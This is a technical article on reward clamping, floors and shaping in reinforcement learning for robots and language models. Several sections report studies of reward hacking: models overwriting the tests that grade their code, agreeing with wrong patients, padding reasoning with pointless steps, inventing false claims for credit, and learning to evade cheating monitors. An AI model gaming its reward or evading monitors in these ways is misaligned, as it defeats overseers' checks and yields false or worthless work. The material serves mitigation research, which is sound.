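The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar failure. Length penalties often cause accuracy to collapse abruptly as answers get shorter, sometimes early in training. GRPO-λ avoids this by applying the length penalty only to groups with enough correct answers. Like a clamp, it doesn't penalize length on problems the model mostly fails, but it lets the designer choose how accurate the model must be before the penalty applies.

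Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used two length rewards, one that penalises wrong answers for their length and one that doesn't. Each prompt told the model how many tokens to use. In the first version, L1-Exact, the reward was

C − 0.0003 × |N − n|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the requested number of tokens and n is the number the model used. The second version, L1-Max, treated N as a maximum:

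C × clip(α × (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The table shows both rewards for a request of 2,000 tokens, assuming that α is 0.0003 in the second formula too.

| Tokens used | L1-Exact, correct | L1-Exact, wrong | L1-Max, correct | L1-Max, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

L1-Max multiplies the length term by C, which is zero for wrong answers, so their length would have no effect on the score even without the clip. The clip's lower limit affects only correct answers, where it keeps the reward from favoring a wrong answer over a long correct one. Without the limit, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score −0.1, below the zero that every wrong answer gets. The limit raises that score to zero.

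Clamping the L1-Exact reward at zero would also give every wrong answer a score of 0, but it would leave the scores of the correct answers in the table unchanged.

The L1-Max model was about as accurate as a version of the same model trained without a length reward, and it often needed only half as many tokens as L1-Exact. So ignoring the length of wrong answers did no obvious harm. But the model trained for 700 steps with the L1-Exact reward before training for only 120 steps with L1-Max. Even during those 120 steps, it got the L1-Exact reward whenever a prompt asked for an exact length. Training also cut off the text at about 4,000 tokens, so wrong answers couldn't keep growing. A model trained with the L1-Max reward from the beginning might behave differently.

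The Korean company Naver trained a larger model in the same order. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it used the exact-length reward for about 300 steps to teach the model to control its length, then the maximum-length reward for about 100 steps to shorten its reasoning where possible.

### Penalties for detected cheating

Suppose a model can either try to solve a programming task or tamper with the tests that grade it. Solving the task earns 1, and so does cheating that goes unnoticed. An honest failure earns 0, and a detected cheat scores −2. If a monitor catches 90% of cheating, the average score from cheating is

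raw: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7

clamped: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

On a hard task with a 5% chance of honest success, an honest attempt has an expected score of 0.05 whether or not scores are clamped. The model maximizes its expected score by trying honestly under raw scores and by cheating under clamped ones. With the clamp, cheating has a higher expected score than honest effort whenever the monitor's miss rate is higher than the model's honest success rate. A larger penalty doesn't change this, so the designer would have to catch at least 95% of cheating to remove the incentive on this task.

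The same reversal occurs within a GRPO group. Suppose that 16 answers include six honest failures and ten cheats, and the monitor catches nine of the cheats. With raw scores, the advantages before scaling average −0.64 for the ten cheats and are +1.06 for each honest failure. With clamped scores, the undetected cheat has an advantage of +0.94 and the other 15 answers have −0.06 each. The cheats now average +0.04, so the update favours cheating over honest attempts.

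Researchers have tested penalties for cheating, but not with a score that stops at zero. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, used two tasks in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to exploit its reward. In one, it can overwrite the tests that grade its code. In the other, it gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. With the best interventions, the model did not exploit the reward significantly more than it had before training, and it performed about as well as models trained without the loophole. The paper also notes that monitors make mistakes and that results vary between training runs.

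In one version of the coding task in Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a program earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The standard penalty for detected cheating is also 3, so a cheat that passes its own rewritten tests scores 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if it is caught. A detected cheat therefore does no worse than an honest program that compiles but fails the tests, which also scores 0.5. A floor at zero would not change the detected cheat's score.

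Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating scores 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time. The second figure fits if the monitor also wrongly penalises 10% of honest programs, whether or not they work. An honest program that fails the tests and is wrongly penalised then scores 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. A floor at zero would raise that score to 0 and the average for honest attempts to about 1.41. Cheating would still average 0.8, because only honest programs ever score below zero here, so the floor would make honesty slightly more attractive.

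A different penalty changes this result. The table shows what a detected cheat would score under the three sizes that Wong and colleagues tested.

| Penalty | Raw score of a detected cheat | With a floor at zero | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the smallest penalty, a cheat that the monitor always caught would still score more than the average honest attempt at a 35% success rate. In the experiments, light or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating at all. With the largest penalty, a detected cheat scores 3 points less than an honest failure. A floor at zero would shrink that gap to the 0.5 points that the honest failure earns for compiling. Without that reward, both would score zero.

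Across their experiments, Wong and colleagues found that monitors suppressed cheating better when they contributed more to the total reward. But heavy penalties also caused failures. With the largest penalty, scaled by the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of the runs ended with the model writing almost only incorrect programs. Realistic monitors also became less accurate during training as the model learned to evade them, so assuming a constant detection rate of 90% is optimistic.

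Their results also support the idea that cheating is most attractive when honest success is rare. Without a monitor, all the runs learned to cheat on the standard problems, of which the model could initially solve about 20%. On an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of the runs learned to cheat, and cheating appeared later.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that larger penalties for cheating worked better than smaller ones. The model had learned to cheat from example answers before reinforcement learning began. Subtracting a fixed amount for each detected cheat brought the cheating rate below 20%, and the model's honest performance recovered and kept improving. A floor would remove the larger penalty's advantage if both penalties pushed a cheating answer below zero.

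### Padding answers to collect points

Some designers also give a language model a score for each step of its reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* with a process reward model, a network that estimates how likely each step is to be correct. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so every extra step adds to the return.

Researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with PPO, adding the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, pointless steps, and eventually with steps of a single word or emoji. Even steps with scores as low as 0.12 increased the return, which reached 146 for one padded solution.

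The model's accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to 30.6%. Standardising the step scores only delayed the drop, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

This is survival bias in text, and it occurred without a clamp because the scores had no negative values. Gao and colleagues fixed it with a ceiling at zero, the reverse of a floor. They chose a threshold η, subtracted it from each step's score r, and replaced any positive result with zero:

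min(r − η, 0).

With a ceiling at zero, a good step earns nothing and a poor step loses points, so extra steps can't raise the return. The table compares the step scores of three solutions under this ceiling and under a floor at zero, using a threshold of 0.8. It leaves out the reward for the final answer.

| Solution | Total of raw step scores | After subtracting 0.8 per step | With a ceiling at zero | With a floor at zero |
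|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good steps, scoring 0.95 each | 4.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus 50 repeated steps at 0.95 | 52.25 | 8.25 | 0 | 8.25 |
| The same, plus 50 nonsense steps at 0.15 | 12.25 | −31.75 | −32.5 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the threshold is enough to discourage nonsense, but the model can still gain by repeating true statements. The ceiling removes that gain and keeps the penalty for nonsense. With the floor, the model can still gain from repetition and is no longer penalized for nonsense.

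Gao and colleagues also tested another remedy, which they call Delta. Each step receives its own score minus the score of the next step:

r(k) − r(k+1).

Each step's reward is its score minus the next step's score, except that the next-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no reward. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, so the total equals the first step's score and the model can't increase it by adding extra steps. A floor at zero would prevent this cancellation by removing the negative rewards. If the scores alternated between 0.9 and 0.2, the model could then earn 0.7 on every other step and lose nothing on the steps between.

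Accuracy was 30.3% with the ceiling, about the same as with the final-answer reward alone. It was 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The two remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but the gain over using no step scores is small enough that it could be due to chance. The combination improved most results on five other models, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

A ceiling also has a possible drawback, because rewards that are never positive can bring back termination bias. In these experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points, so a problem that required doubtful steps losing 2 points in total would be worth attempting only if the chance of success was above 40%. Otherwise, the model would score higher on average by stopping early with a wrong answer. The step penalties therefore have to be small compared with the reward for solving the problem.

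Padding an answer can also raise a model's reward when the whole answer gets a single score. In another task from Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies of famous people. The score included the share of claims that were true, plus 2/15 of a point for each claim, up to 2 points. If a biography makes five claims and three are true, these two parts add up to 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27. Adding ten false claims raises the total to 0.2 + 2 = 2.2. The share of true claims can't fall below zero, so the most the model can lose by inventing facts is less than what it gains from the extra detail.

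The model learned to exploit this loophole. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 during training, while the share of true claims fell from 23% to 11%. When detail counted for half as much, the share of true claims rose to 49%. Wong and colleagues then kept the loophole but penalised biographies that another language model flagged as exploiting it. An early version of this monitor had almost no effect. With a more capable judge, a stricter threshold and easier subjects, the detail score stayed at 0.40 and 32% of the claims were true.

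## How can a designer get the stability and keep the penalties?

A designer can prevent early falls, or protect the critic from large penalties, without giving every bad step the same reward. Some alternatives to a clamp distinguish small mistakes from serious ones better than others, and some bring back part of the incentive to end episodes early.

Suppose a step earns a task reward of 1 and has a penalty p. The table shows the reward the learning algorithm receives for three values of p. The sigmoid in the last row is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

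| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 2 | p = 10 | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, 1 − p | 0.5 | −1 | −9 | None |
| Clamp at zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp at zero, then add 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Multiply by e^(−0.2p) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Multiply by e^(−p²/10) | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Floor at −5 | 0.5 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Sigmoid of the raw reward | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.0001 | 0 |

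A designer can also leave these rewards alone and change what the algorithm assumes when an episode ends.

### Terms outside the clamp

The smallest change is to exempt the most important terms from the clamp. If the penalty of 10 for hitting a person is exempt, the example step has a reward of −9, the same as its raw reward.

The drawback is that rewards can be negative again. Suppose the robot earns an average of 0.5 per step after the clamp, and the exempt penalty for hitting someone is 10. If it hits someone on one step in 100, the penalty averages 0.1 per step, so the robot still does better by continuing. An untrained robot that hits someone on one step in ten averages −0.5 per step, so it does better by falling over and ending the episode. Exempting a penalty is therefore safest when the event is rare from the start, or when the designer phases the penalty in gradually, as Kumar and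 colleagues did with the A1.

*Shape Your Body* exempts a small bonus instead of a penalty. Its reward for each step is

total = tracking + c × (0.05 − penalties)

reward = max(0, total) + c × 0.05,

where tracking is worth up to 3 and c is a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1. (The software also multiplies everything by the step length of 0.02 seconds.) The bonus after the clamp gives a robot that is always at the floor a slight reason to keep going. With γ = 0.99, it adds up to a return of 5, compared with 0 for ending the episode at once. It does nothing to separate a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 10.

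The coefficient c does more to separate them. When c is 0, only the tracking rewards count, and these are never negative, so the clamp has no effect. When c is 0.1, the example's penalties shrink to 0.05, 0.2 and 1, so the clamped rewards are 0.95, 0.8 and 0, ignoring the bonuses. The last two rewards become equal only later, as c grows, when the robot should be making fewer such mistakes.

In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025), the coefficient rises after a successful episode and falls after a failed one, and the change grows with the length of the streak. If the basic change is 0.01, three successes in a row raise the coefficient by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Unlike penalties on a fixed schedule, these weaken again when a robot starts to fail. With the best network, the coefficient averaged 0.88 across 50 robots at the end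 of training, so many robots never faced the full penalties for long. Bohlinger and Peters credit this curriculum with faster and more stable training, especially for humanoids, but they report no run without it.

In *Shape Your Body*, the same coefficient controls when an episode ends. At first, an episode ends if the robot's body drops below 80% of its normal standing height, but this threshold falls to 0% as c rises to 1. The robot can then lie on the ground and still collect the bonus, but it stays on its feet because lying down loses the tracking reward. Termination bias also matters less by then, since falling no longer ends the episode.

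### Multiplying by the penalties

Another approach is to let penalties shrink the task reward instead of subtracting from it. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained a small four-legged robot, the Mini Cheetah, to run at up to 3.75 metres per second. They added up the positive and negative terms separately and combined them as

reward = positive × e^(0.2 × negative).

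For the example step, this gives 0.90, 0.67 and 0.14. The reward stays above zero, and a worse step always gets a lower reward. Ji and colleagues wanted a positive reward because it discourages the robot from ending episodes early. They also subtract 10 when the robot's body hits the ground, which is less than the reward for two steps of perfect tracking (6 each).

*Walk These Ways* (2022) uses the same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.2. The concern there was that penalties could overwhelm the task reward, and the robot would then abandon its task or end the episode.

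Multiplication corrects some of the reversals that a clamp causes. In the example of the robot climbing a ledge under a squared torque penalty, the smooth climb, with one unit of torque on each of four steps, now earns 4 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 3.27. The violent climb, with all four units on one step, earns 3 + e^(−3.2) ≈ 3.04. Under the clamp, the smooth climb earned 0 and the violent climb earned 3. However, bunching a fixed total of penalties still raises the reward slightly. Four penalties of 1 on separate steps leave the robot with 3.27, while a single penalty of 4 leaves it with 3.45.

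A penalty also can't take away more than the step's task reward. If a robot is making almost no progress and its task reward is 0.05, even the worst collision can lower its reward by only 0.05. And the task reward must never be negative, because a penalty would then improve the score. For example, a penalty of 10 would change a task reward of −0.2 to −0.03.

For very large penalties, the exponential is almost as flat as a clamp. Penalties of 30 and 40 leave rewards of 0.0025 and 0.0003, a difference of about 0.002, although the raw rewards differ by 10. A robot that flails at the start of training could spend most of its steps in this range. With a multiplier of 0.02, the two rewards would be 0.55 and 0.45, but a penalty of 0.5 would then lower the reward by only 0.01. A designer who switches from subtraction to multiplication therefore has to retune the penalty weights.

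The reward flattens much sooner if the formula squares the penalties. Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, trained a four-legged Go1 robot with

reward = positive × e^(−negative² / σ).

With σ = 10, a penalty of 2 leaves 0.67 of the task reward, the same as in Ji and colleagues' formula. But a penalty of 0.5 removes only about 2%, and a penalty of 10 leaves 0.00005 instead of 0.14. This version suits a designer who wants to tolerate small faults and suppress moderate ones. It is a poor choice if the robot has to learn to correct very bad behaviour.

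Atanassov and colleagues write that the strictly positive reward improves stability, but they did not test its effect separately. Their other tests show that the reward alone wasn't enough to get the robot to jump. The robot first learned to jump in place, and some training episodes started with it already in the air and moving upward. Without those starts, it never learned the jump. When they skipped the first stage and trained long jumps directly, the robot ended up standing still, even though its average reward was high. With the full curriculum, the real robot jumped 90 centimetres.

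### A floor below zero

A designer can keep the clamp but lower its minimum. With a floor of −5, the step rewards in the example become 0.5, −1 and −5, and every penalty up to 6 counts in full. The critic's targets also stay limited, because no return can fall below −500 when γ = 0.99.

Termination bias comes back, but the designer can now calculate a termination penalty that is sure to remove it. With a floor of m, continuing can never be worth less than γ × m / (1 − γ), so a termination penalty of that size is always enough if terminating and continuing give the same immediate reward. For a floor at −5, this is 495, which is large enough on its own to disturb the critic. For a floor at −0.1, it is only 9.9, but the example step would then reach the floor at a penalty of 1.1. A smaller termination penalty will often work, because few robots stay at the floor forever, but it is not guaranteed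 to.

*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes several rewards of this kind from a competition with 425 teams. Each team trained a simulated human with a prosthetic leg to walk at changing speeds and in changing directions. Each step scored 10 points minus the squared errors in velocity and a small penalty for muscle effort.

Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, found that his agents would just stand still. At a requested speed of 1.25 metres per second, standing still loses only about 1.6 of the 10 points. He multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, which reduced the reward for standing still to about −2. He then added penalties for faults such as stiff knees and crossed legs, and capped their sum at 9. With both caps, the lowest possible reward per step is 10 − 12 − 9 = −11.

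The second cap, 9 points, is slightly below the 10 points for perfect velocity. An agent that moved exactly as requested therefore earned at least 1 point however bad its posture, and a step's reward was negative only if the velocity was also wrong. This kept the added penalties from outweighing the main task, but further faults added no penalty once the sum reached 9. Ljungström thought the penalties helped the agent learn to walk faster by ruling out known bad positions, but probably limited exploration.

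The sixth-placed team used a much harsher floor. For the first seven hours, it trained its agent with an easier reward based on relative velocity error. It then gave −1 for any step that scored below 9.5 points and between 0 and 1 for anything better. An untrained agent would have received −1 on almost every step, but this one could already walk. Adding the two-stage reward raised the average score from 8,355 to 9,098 and cut the fall rate from 36% to 21%. These figures reflect both stages, so they don't isolate the floor's effect.

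The third-placed team's agent earned between about 7 and 10 points on every step, and the team reported that these always-positive rewards slowed learning significantly. It subtracted 8 from each reward and multiplied the result by 0.1, so that poor steps earned negative rewards. Avoiding negative rewards can therefore slow learning even when the designer erases no penalties.

### Changing the value of an ending

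*AGILE* removes termination bias and leaves the penalties on ordinary steps as they are. It changes the reward on an episode's last step to

r + γ·V(s) − σ for a bad ending, such as a fall

r + γ·V(s) + σ for a good ending, such as reaching a goal

r + γ·V(s) for a neutral ending, such as a time limit,

where V(s) is the critic's prediction for the final state and σ is 5.

Take the earlier robot that loses 0.5 per step and whose critic predicts −50, so that a fall normally has an advantage of +49.5. With the new rule, the advantage is

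−0.5 + 0.99 × (−50) − 5 − (−50) = −5.

If the robot is walking well, earns 1 per step and has a predicted return of 100, a fall also has an advantage of −5. A fixed termination penalty can't adjust in this way. It would have to exceed 49.5 for the first robot and could be zero for the second.

For the robot that walks well, the advantage is −5, compared with −99 for an ordinary fall, but the offset builds up as the critic learns. The critic's prediction for a final state is part of its next target, so each update can lower that prediction further. In the limit, the critic values a fall as though the robot repeated its last step forever and lost an extra 5 each time. *AGILE* puts the total effect at 500 for γ = 0.99. The result resembles the absorbing states that Kostrikov and colleagues used in imitation learning, except that the designer sets the offset by hand.

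The same loop can spread the critic's mistakes, because a wrong prediction for a final state feeds into later targets. If the critic's error rises after a designer turns the method on, *AGILE* recommends reducing σ or fixing the underlying reward.

In an experiment with five seeds, a simulated Booster T1 humanoid learned to stand up from the ground. More episodes ran to the time limit with the new rule than with a hand-tuned termination penalty, and the results varied much less between seeds. This is good evidence that the rule beats a fixed termination penalty on at least one task, but the experiment did not test a clamp. The developers used σ = 5 for all their tasks without further tuning.

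Because the method leaves the example rewards at 0.5, −1 and −9, large penalties can still upset the critic. *AGILE* therefore divides every reward by

s × k × 1/√(1 − γ²) + 0.01,

where s is a running standard deviation of the rewards and k is a correction based on the spread of the returns. The square-root term, about 7.1 for γ = 0.99, allows for rewards adding up over many steps. If the whole expression came to 10, the example rewards would be 0.05, −0.1 and −0.9, so no penalty would disappear. The offset σ comes after this division, which is why one value can suit tasks with very different reward scales.

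This normalisation works like Pop-Art, but it rescales the rewards instead of the critic's targets. When the developers multiplied all the rewards for a walking task by 100, it restored performance to nearly its original level. It helped only modestly at the original scale. It does not make a rare penalty smaller relative to ordinary rewards, so a designer may still need to cap a single penalty that dominates the critic's errors, as Zhang and colleagues did.

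### Smooth limits for language models

For a language model trained with GRPO, removing the clamp is often the best remedy, since GRPO can use negative scores as easily as positive ones. A designer who prefers non-negative scores can give failures small positive rewards. *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026) does this for models that search a graph for an answer. A correct answer earns 1, or 0.6 if the model formatted its actions badly. A wrong answer earns 0.3 if the model used the right format and found new evidence, 0.2 for the format alone, and 0.1 for at least giving an answer. A floor at zero would change none of these scores, and the model can still learn from a group of wrong answers which failures were better.

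Extreme scores are harder to plan for when they come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores have no natural zero and can be arbitrarily high or low. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore compare each answer with a reference answer that the original model wrote to the same prompt. If the scores are r and r_ref, the new reward is

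sigmoid(r − r_ref).

An answer as good as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. In the standard model of preferences, this reward is the probability the reward model assigns to the new answer being preferred to the reference. Fu and colleagues normally average over ten reference answers, but using one worked about as well.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO and had another model compare its answers from before and after the training. The table shows the trained model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, where 50% means no improvement. They chose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on a separate test set.

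| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All five methods produced a good model at some point. The sigmoid's advantage was that the model stayed good even after a second pass, which gives the designer more time to stop training. With the raw score, the model collapsed. It answered one request for presentation slides with ornate nonsense, which the reward model evidently scored highly.

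Most of this evidence supports an upper limit on rewards. The win rate dropped after the raw score passed about 6, and a fixed ceiling on the score reduced the problem. The clipped version also had a ceiling, but that ceiling rose with the average score. A floor at zero doesn't limit high rewards, so it would probably not have prevented this collapse. Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO and saw no reward hacking with or without the sigmoid, which they attribute to the absence of a critic.

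The sigmoid maps very low scores to almost equal rewards. Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 from the score for each token beyond 300 before they apply the sigmoid. If an answer would otherwise score the same as the reference, 100 extra tokens lower its reward from 0.5 to 0.27. If it would otherwise score 6 below the reference, the same tokens lower its reward from 0.0025 to 0.0009. The length penalty is about 150 times weaker for the bad answer, so it does little to discourage long answers from a model that usually gives bad ones. Subtracting the length penalty after the sigmoid would make it equally strong for every answer, but the reward would no longer have a lower limit.

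GRPO can recover much of the difference between low scores. Suppose four answers score 6, 7, 8 and 9 below the reference. A clamp at zero would give them all the same reward. The sigmoid gives them tiny but different rewards, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.64, −0.05, −0.68 and −0.91. Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens this effect when the rewards are extremely close. With PPO and a critic, the differences would stay tiny unless the program also rescaled the advantages.

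The log-sigmoid keeps the penalties that the sigmoid flattens. For scores of 0.5, −1 and −9 relative to the reference, it gives −0.47, −1.31 and −9.00. It is nearly flat for very good answers but nearly linear for very bad ones. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives this function and recommends it because it emphasizes improving poor answers. The function also makes it hard for a model to compensate for a harmful answer by being extremely helpful, since the gain from extra helpfulness soon levels off. Models trained this way to be both helpful and harmless improved substantially over those trained on the original scores. But the function has no lower limit, so one terrible answer can still destabilize a critic. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it had the highest win rate of the five at its best checkpoint and then lost its lead.

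### Checks to run during training

A designer who keeps a clamp can measure how much it matters. Suppose a delivery robot has two possible policies and a penalty of 5 for each collision. The totals are undiscounted and cover 1,000 steps.

| | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on a step without a collision | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Steps with a collision | 2 | 40 |
| Share of steps at the floor | 0.2% | 4% |
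| Raw total | 490 | 400 |
| Clamped total | 499 | 576 |

The easiest thing to measure is the share of steps at the floor, which takes one line of code before the clamp. If that share starts at 80% and falls to nearly zero, this suggests the clamp mainly helped the robot through its early mistakes. If it stays high, the robot is still training without many of its penalties.

A low share of steps at the floor can be misleading, though. The fast policy is at the floor on only 4% of its steps, but those are exactly the steps where it collides. The penalties on those steps total 200, and the clamp removes 176 of that. A designer should therefore also record how much penalty the clamp removes and what share of collisions happen at the floor.

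Plotting the raw and clamped returns on the same chart shows whether they diverge. If the robot gradually switches from the cautious policy to the fast one, its clamped total rises from 499 to 576 while its raw total falls from 490 to 400. Someone who saw only the clamped curve would think training was going well. Fu and colleagues similarly spotted the collapse of their language models by plotting the win rate beside the reward model's score.

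The raw return can be misleading early in training because it depends on episode length. A robot that falls immediately has a raw return near zero. If it learns to stay up but still moves clumsily, its raw return may drop to −30 even though it has improved. The chart should also include episode length and a direct measure of the task, such as speed error or completed deliveries. *AGILE* treats a rising reward with no progress on the task as a sign of reward hacking, and recommends watching videos of the robot because charts alone can mislead. On video, it would have been obvious that the Go1 was earning its high reward by standing still.

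The most informative check is to compare which policies rank highest under each reward. The designer saves copies of the policy throughout training, adds a few simple ones such as standing still or falling at once, and runs them all on the same test episodes. Both returns can be calculated from the same recordings, because the clamp doesn't affect how a finished policy behaves. In the example, the cautious policy ranks first under the raw reward and the fast one ranks first under the clamped reward. The designer can then watch both and decide which is better. Sometimes the policy that ranks first under the clamped reward is better, because the raw penalties were too harsh.

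This comparison covers only the policies the designer has saved. If training with the clamp never produced a cautious policy, the ranking can't show that one would have scored better. Training a few more robots with a lower floor, or with one of the other remedies, gives the designer a wider range of policies to compare. *AGILE* recommends at least five seeds before drawing conclusions, since a single good run may be luck.
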